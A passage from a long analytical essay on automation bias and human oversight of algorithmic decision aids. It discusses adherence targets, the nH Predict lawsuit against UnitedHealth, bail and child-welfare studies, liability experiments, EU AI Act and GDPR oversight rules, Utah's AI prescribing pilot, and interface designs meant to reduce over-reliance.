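Employers can require workers to give a written reason for each override. The radiologist in the invented example overrules her software on 100 of every 1,000 scans. If each explanation takes three minutes, she spends five hours on them, which she could save by agreeing with the software. The requirement might make her reconsider a careless override, but it takes just as much time when she is right. Having to type in corrections made online workers in a study by Beck and colleagues reject fewer figures,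 both wrong and correct.

An adherence target sets how often a worker's decisions should match the aid's. With a target of 95%, the radiologist could overrule the software on only 50 scans in 1,000, so she would have to give up half her overrides. She doesn't know which of them are mistaken, so she may keep the ones that are easiest to defend to a manager.

Organisations use discipline to enforce their targets. Kellogg and colleagues describe a study by Pachidi and colleagues of a telecommunications company that told its salespeople which customers to approach. The salespeople could not see what the recommendations were based on, and often thought other customers were better prospects. Because they earned commission, following bad advice could lose them money, so they only pretended to comply. The company eventually fired many of them.

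It's unclear whether the salespeople or the algorithm picked better customers. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that research generally lacks comparisons between algorithmic systems and the processes they replaced. They also start from a theory that managers and workers will fight over control. Many of their examples come from platforms such as Uber and Upwork, which can cut workers off automatically and so replace them more easily than a hospital can replace a radiologist.

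Some decision aids are plainly useful. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used an algorithm to decide which messages to put first. The algorithm identified the word "ibuprofen" as 16 times more predictive of a need for emergency help than "suicide", which a volunteer would probably not have guessed. The average wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

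### The nH Predict case

A US lawsuit about a program called nH Predict may show how far an adherence target can turn a forecast into a decision. The program forecasts how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The insurer UnitedHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The program's operator, naviHealth, began working for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and became part of the group in 2020.

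In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. A coordinator may approve a stay but not deny one. If she can't determine that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that the program is for planning the patient's discharge, for instance by showing that someone will need help at home.

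Even on this account, the forecast can affect what happens to a patient, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review each stay. A patient with a forecast of 14 days may face a review sooner than a similar patient with a forecast of 25. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health-news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so hardly any coordinator could meet the goal patient by patient. If it applied to a coordinator's average, 50 such patients would have 1,000 forecast days between them and a margin of ten days. One patient who needed 11 extra days would exceed that margin, and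 the coordinator would meet the goal only if other patients left earlier than forecast.

The plaintiffs are patients and the estates of patients who have died. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. The plaintiffs allege in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that UnitedHealth refused to pay for more than about 19 days of his follow-up care. They also allege that nH Predict's "recommendations" dictate coverage in practice and that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from them. UnitedHealth denied this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* in September 2026. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

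The plaintiffs also cite a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of claims for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the program, and the investigation covered other automated tools too. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide post-acute care.

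A more dramatic figure, a "90% error rate" for the AI, is weaker still. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Wendell Potter (2026) responded to social-media posts that used it. The figure comes from the complaint's claim about how many denials were reversed on appeal. If patients appeal ten denials out of 1,000 and win nine, at least nine denials were wrong, but we learn little about the other 990, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

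In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims based on the insurance contract survived. They concern whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March then required UnitedHealth to disclose much about how nH Predict is used, but not its source code. The company must hand over documents from its internal AI Review Board, and records going back to November 2017 of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined post-acute care coordinators. The court did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions, since that is a question for a later stage.

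UnitedHealth told the court that the personnel records do not include managers' notes and may omit informal reprimands. If a coordinator changed her decisions after her manager spoke to her, the records might not show it.

The case is still far from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and told both sides to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. In September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked for proposals to extend the other deadlines. As of 18 September, the Georgetown Litigation Tracker listed no ruling on a class action or on the merits.

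UnitedHealth could win the contract claim even if the target worked as STAT described, because a doctor might personally review every denial while a coordinator, worried about her average, decided which patients the doctor reviewed and when. Laws that require a human to make the final decision have the same problem, because the pressure may fall on someone earlier in the process.

### Judges and child-welfare screeners

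Officials often have more room to disagree with an aid than UnitedHealth's coordinators are said to have. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied judges in Virginia who received a score for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. The judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, the judges seemed to use the scores less.

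Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because they reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. A judge who overrides the score for this reason can still agree with its prediction. A target for following the score would count her decision as a departure, and would in effect change the purpose of the sentence.

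In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The discretion left to judges added to a racial disparity, and requiring a reason did not prevent this.

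In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by comparing cases in which Kentucky judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. She thinks it protected judges from blame, because if someone they released then committed a violent crime, they could point out that the system had recommended release. The judges may have wanted to release more people all along but been afraid to. If so, the recommendation reduced their fear of blame for releasing people, but added pressure to do what it recommended.

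The best evidence that officials can recognise a wrong score comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families, and nobody told the workers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The tool had changed the workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

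They could do this because they knew things the score left out, such as what the caller had just told them. In the overlap model's terms, the score repeated relatively little of their information. The study treats the corrected score as the truth, but that score is also only an estimate, so we can't tell how many children the overrides protected. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers at the same agency for a 2022 study and found that pressure from the organisation was one of the things that affected how much they relied on the score.

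People who are free to choose when to follow an aid may choose in a biased way. One version of this is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In one of their three experiments in the Netherlands, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone when it fitted a stereotype of that person's ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

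The evidence about officials themselves is weaker. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that the civil servants were wary because the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal had recently exposed the tax authority's use of a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that civil servants are less prone to the bias.

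None of the three experiments found automation bias in the sense of people following an algorithm more than a human adviser. This fits the results from the West Point cadets.

### Blame for overriding and blame for following

A clinician also has to consider the risk that a patient will sue. The patient's lawyer can ask why she ignored a warning if she overrules an aid that was right, or why she didn't use her own judgement if she follows one that was wrong. She has to choose before she knows whether the aid is right.

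Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), measured how large these risks might be. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and said whether they sided with the patient who was suing. The brain bleed results were roughly as follows.

| What the AI had done | Participants siding with the patient |
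|---|---|
| Flagged the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |
| No AI | 56% |
| Missed the bleed too | 50% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore added about 17 percentage points to the share of participants who blamed the radiologist. She got little protection when the AI missed the same thing she did. Half the participants still blamed her, and that share was not statistically significantly different from the share who blamed her when there was no AI. The lung-cancer case showed the same pattern.

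These results suggest that lawsuits push radiologists to follow the AI more when it flags something than when it doesn't. A radiologist takes a legal risk if she ignores a spot the AI marked, even if she thinks it is harmless, while ordering an unnecessary scan will rarely bring her to court. The experiment doesn't show what jurors would think of a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a patient through needless surgery. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to reduce the blame on the radiologist, so her lawyer might protect her by presenting the AI's false-alarm rate.

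For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection. A doctor therefore can't protect herself from blame by always choosing standard care.

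Mock jurors who read a short description of a case hear no expert witnesses and don't deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors respond to the blame they expect, so a doctor who has heard only that juries punish people for ignoring AI may follow its advice more than her legal risk justifies.

### When overrides make results worse

The strongest argument for limiting discretion is that many people use it badly. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one hired workers who left sooner.

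If those managers had noticed strengths that the test missed, their exceptions should have turned out well. The researchers also found no sign that the people hired as exceptions produced more, as they might have if managers had been looking for productive workers instead of loyal ones. Managers may have overrated their impressions from interviews, or preferred people they liked. Most people left these jobs quickly, so staying was a sensible measure of success. Originality in a designer is harder to measure, and a test may predict it badly.

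Overrides by judges are harder to assess because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this by using the roughly random assignment of bail cases to judges, some of whom release many more defendants than others. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

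The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. Limiting every judge's overrides would prevent many of the majority's mistakes, but also this minority's good decisions.

These results conflict less with the Allegheny study than they seem to. The hotline workers had fresh information from a caller and often saw scores distorted by a fault, while the bail judges overrode an algorithm that was working as intended. People can be good at catching gross errors and still be poor at improving on a working aid. What counts as an error also depends on the goal. Angelova and colleagues judged decisions by misconduct before trial, but a judge who released a mother so that she could look after her children might have had another goal.

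### How good an override has to be

The invented radiologist's record shows why even a skilled person can lower accuracy by overriding.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| She overrides | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The software is wrong on 10% of all scans but on 30% of the scans where she overrules it, so she is three times as good as chance at picking out its errors. Yet in every 100 overrides, she loses 70 correct readings and gains 30. When there are only two possible answers and all errors count equally, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

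Errors seldom count equally. Let *q* be the share of her overrides that are right, *b* the harm that a right override prevents and *c* the harm that a wrong one does. Overrides do good on balance if:

*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

*q* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose missing a cancer is ten times as bad as calling back a healthy woman. If the software clears a woman and the radiologist wants to call her back, *b* is 10 and *c* is 1, so the radiologist needs to be right only about 9% of the time. If the software flags a woman and the radiologist wants to clear her, the values swap and the radiologist needs to be right about 91% of the time. A hospital could reasonably let radiologists call back any woman on their own judgement but ask a colleague to confirm before they clear a woman the software has flagged. A single adherence target would treat both kinds of override alike and discourage both.

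An employer therefore has a good case for limiting discretion if it has followed up the overrides and found that they do more harm than good, with errors weighted by their seriousness. An override log alone isn't enough to show this. The aid must also serve the same goal as the decision, which Virginia's risk score did not do for young defendants. The case is weaker where workers regularly learn information that the aid doesn't have, or where nobody would notice if the aid broke down. If Allegheny County had made its scores binding, the workers could not have corrected for the fault.

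UnitedHealth's reported target would be hard to defend by this standard even if nH Predict forecast average stays perfectly. A group of patients with an average stay of 20 days can include some who need ten days and others who need 40. A coordinator who has met a patient can sometimes see a need for a shorter or longer stay that a forecast based on similar patients may miss.

Even when an organisation is justified in limiting workers' judgement, the workers lose the part of the job that called for it and the chance to find out whether it was any good. The low-performing judges might have improved if someone had shown them how their overrides turned out, but judges who aren't allowed to override have no such outcomes to learn from. Some workers also lose money, as the salespeople expected to when the algorithm sent them to customers who wouldn't buy.

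A person who uses a decision aid may also remain responsible for decisions she no longer controls. Half the mock jurors blamed the radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI, and they could not have known whether her hospital had made it hard for her to disagree with it. An employer that tells its staff to follow an aid could remove this burden by agreeing in writing to take responsibility for the results.

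## Laws that rely on a human to check the machine

Many laws allow a risky automated system only if a person reviews its output. A bank may use a program to score loan applicants, for example, if an employee makes the final decision. The employee is then responsible for catching the program's mistakes, even if the bank doesn't give her enough time. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce rules of this kind, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), but the EU's are more specific.

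### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. It divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The provider can build these safeguards into the system or tell the deployer which ones to put in place.

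According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in their workplace. Otherwise, they are free to organise their staff as they choose. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or mentions adherence targets, although a worker who risks dismissal for overriding the system arguably lacks the authority the Act requires.

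Knowing about automation bias doesn't always prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong directives. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, when the bias also depends on where and how people use a system. A provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance but can't reduce their caseload.

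The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's students missed about as many events in pairs as they did alone. But two people who check separately can still make the same mistake if both start from the system's suggested match. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

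None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Under Article 111 of the Act, most systems in use by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

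The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The bodies responsible for them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Companies therefore have no official standard for what effective oversight involves. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that they only gave Brussels more time.

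### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, an older EU rule that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

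The word "solely" suggests that an organization could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method only in broad terms and kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

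The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA could avoid the rules by calling its score preparation for someone else's decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it. An agency whose score plays this role must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions and give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

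UnitedHealth says its doctors, not nH Predict, decide whether to deny care, an argument similar to SCHUFA's. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind American courts, but it shows that a court can consider more than who formally makes the decision.

The ruling's reach is less clear because it depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). But this pattern doesn't prove that the banks relied on the score. A loan officer who studied every application carefully might turn down nearly the same people without it. To test this, a bank could have officers judge some applications with the score hidden. If they refused 95% of low-scoring applicants when they saw the score and 60% when they didn't, the score would be determining the outcome in many cases.

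Article 22 may change. In March, EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal under which the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between EU governments had dropped this change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

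### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks these rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, which does little if adding a token reviewer is enough to comply. Others stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, but officials often do so badly. The rest require oversight to be "meaningful", for instance by giving reviewers training or explanations, and Green found little evidence that such measures work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and likewise found that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

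Green's second claim is that these policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that couldn't defend an algorithm on its own merits can promise that an official will check each result. If the algorithm then does harm, people focus more on why the official didn't stop it than on why the agency bought it. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

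The hypothetical radiologist's results illustrate his first claim. Most of her overrides are wrong, so a law requiring her review would add errors if the hospital could otherwise let the software decide. But she does even worse without the software, so patients would benefit if the law allowed the hospital to use software it otherwise could not. Weak oversight alone is not enough reason to reject a tool, but it is a serious problem when a regulator has approved a tool that would be unsafe on its own, expecting people to catch its errors.

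### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't catch a machine's errors may still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the nearest human similarly protects the technology and the companies behind it by taking the blame.

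One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

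Much of the press coverage blamed the pilots. Elish argues that this drew attention away from the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then required them to do it in an emergency. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants. The pilots did make serious mistakes, and other crews had coped with similar sensor failures. But even if the pilots deserved some of the blame, the people who designed the warning and planned the training had made those mistakes more likely.

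A law that requires human oversight can create a moral crumple zone by putting a particular person in charge of a system she didn't choose. The mock jurors' readiness to blame the radiologist suggests the risk is real. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, which could help, but only if regulators check how much of each overseers actually have.

### What a human reviewer can still do

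People are better at some kinds of oversight than others. They can catch rare but gross errors, especially if they have information the system lacks, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. Someone who sees only the system's own data is less likely to notice them.

Appeals give the reviewer such information. A woman refused a loan can explain that the debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name. Her appeal also points the reviewer to a case that is more likely than most to contain an error, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it among thousands of correct decisions. But appeals reveal only the errors that people notice and have a reason to report, so they don't reveal loans that the bank should have refused.

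People may also want a human to answer for a decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. An official can explain her decision, apologise for it and lose her job over it, so she has a reason to take care. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time and power to decide differently. An official who lacks them is a "moral crumple zone", meaning that she takes the blame for mistakes she had little control over.

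Regulators can also test whether oversight works instead of assuming it does. They could mix known errors into a reviewer's ordinary cases and count how many she catches. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and she catches 60% of its errors, 0.8% of decisions will still contain one, plus any errors she introduces. The regulator could decide whether that is acceptable before approving the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight is effective, while such experiments are expensive and depend on the setting. For example, a hospital that passed with well-rested staff might fail on a night shift.

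### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that reduces human review of an AI's prescriptions as the AI treats more patients. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments to patients who haven't seen a doctor. The pilot runs for one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

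The table shows how likely the physician is to come across at least one example of an error that affects one patient in 100, or one in 1,000. The weekly sample size of 20 patients is invented.

| Stage | Patients reviewed | Error affecting 1 in 100 | Error affecting 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 98% | 33% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 18% | 2% |

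In the first stage, the AI is a decision aid, and the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. She is likely to see mistakes the AI makes often, but may never see a rare one. If she has only the answers and photos that the patient gave the AI, she can't tell what the patient left out. She also can't yet know how the treatment will turn out.

From the 101st patient on, the AI makes the decision itself. The physician sees four times as many cases in this stage as in the first, so she is more likely to find uncommon errors, and if she reviews the cases late enough, she may learn of side effects. But by the time she reviews a case, the patient may have already used the wrong treatment. Objecting also takes more effort, because someone has to contact the patient and change the prescription. In Beck's study, extra work of this kind made online workers more reluctant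 to reject figures.

The weekly sample protects very few patients, but it can reveal a sudden change. If an update made the AI wrong for one patient in ten, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the errors 88% of the time. A steady error rate of one in 100 could go unnoticed for much longer. With 200 new patients a week, an average of about 11 would get a wrong prescription by the time one turned up in a sample. If the physician samples only the prescriptions that the AI issues, she will also never see the patients it wrongly turned away.

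These figures assume that the physician recognises every error she sees. If she finds nothing wrong with the first 500 patients, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If she notices only half the errors, the limit rises to about 1.2%. A clean record could therefore mean that the AI is good or that she approves too readily. Utah could find out which by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions for invented patients to the first stage and counting how many she rejects.

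## Designs meant to keep people from over-relying

When planted errors show that a reviewer misses too many mistakes, her employer's easiest remedy is to warn her that the aid can be wrong, but such warnings have often failed. Nearly half of the students who used an aid in Manzey's study accepted a wrong diagnosis despite being warned. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's lessons on the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors, perhaps because people can remember to doubt an aid when it gives an instruction but have no cue to doubt it when it is silent.

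Longer training doesn't fully prevent over-reliance either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, AI-trained physicians given sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given advice with errors.

Employers can also make people answer for their results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with airline pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to work carefully. In a later experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among those who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. The effect probably depends on what people have to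 answer for, since a radiologist has a reason to look again if she must answer for missed cancers, but not if she must answer for overriding the tool.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will reject advice if the reasons for it are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three sets of tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

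Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think such results depend on how much effort an explanation saves. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose from an error. A simple version uses *p* for the chance that the aid is right, *L* for the user's loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *v* for the effort of checking. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth doing when:

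(1 − *p*) × *L* > *v*

Suppose a wrong answer creates 20 minutes of extra work for the user and the aid is right 90% of the time. Checking an answer then saves her 2 minutes on average, so a check is worth making if it takes 1 minute but not if it takes 3. An explanation that shortens the check from 3 minutes to 1 should reduce over-reliance, while one that takes 3 minutes to read should not. If the aid is right 98% of the time, a check saves only 24 seconds on average, so even a 1-minute check isn't worth her time. If she is a doctor, the check might still be well worth making for her patient, who loses far more from a wrong diagnosis than she does.

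Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, but not when they were easy. On the hard mazes, explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money, although a bonus had made no clear difference to Beck's online workers.

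In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. To judge an AI's argument about the meaning of a passage, for example, a person more or less has to read the passage. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram much faster. This may be why explanations helped in a simulation by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI that also highlighted the areas its assessment was based on. On cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI wrong, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time without the highlighting and about 17% with it. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible. All six worked at one centre, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

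Explanations can also make an AI seem more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and gave only some of them explanations. People who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with following more wrong advice. After the researchers accounted for these two attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for its wrong one. The researchers varied the explanations but only measured the attitudes, so the results don't prove that either attitude caused the errors. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 clinical studies and similarly concluded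 that explanations can lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations too much.

The results therefore don't contradict each other. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it lets the user check the AI's answer quickly and she does check it. If she only notices that the AI has given reasons, she may trust it more without checking anything. Explaining the marks an aid places on an image can't do much about omission errors, because when the aid overlooks a cancer, there is no mark to explain.

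### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion without thinking, rather than making the suggestion easier to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such designs "cognitive forcing functions". They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some workers saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or first make their own choice, which they could then revise.

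The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a firm that chose its software by user satisfaction might well reject them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

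Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people follow less of the AI's correct advice. Whether forcing improves accuracy overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose it raises a radiologist's accuracy by 20 percentage points on scans the software misreads and lowers it by 5 points on scans the software reads correctly. Overall accuracy then improves only if the software is wrong on more than 20% of scans, and most hospitals would not buy software that bad. A hospital might still want forcing at a lower error rate if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

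Deciding first doesn't guarantee that a person will keep a correct answer. The West Point cadets and Rosbach's pathologists all answered before they saw the AI's advice, and some still switched from right to wrong. Deciding first also doesn't stop a radiologist from double-counting evidence that she and the software share. It does record what she thought before she saw the advice, which a hospital can use to estimate how well she performs without it. The estimate will be too low if she puts less effort into her first answer because she knows help is coming.

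### A separate warning for each case

Doctors could save effort if they knew which AI recommendations to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of telling them. The study randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

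Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also got a two-part nudge (a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices). The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The nudge might also have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, in which case it reduced automation bias by less. Because the trial tested both parts of the nudge together, it is unclear whether a general accuracy figure alone would have been enough.

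The errors in this trial were probably easier for other models to catch than ChatGPT's own errors would be. The researchers made them up, so there was no particular reason for the three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, perhaps because a disease is rare or the description is misleading, other models may make the same mistake and give the recommendation a green light. A physician who has learned to check less carefully when the light is green would then be less likely to notice. The traffic light is in effect a second decision aid that people can over-rely on. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors would show how serious this problem is.

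### Learning from outcomes

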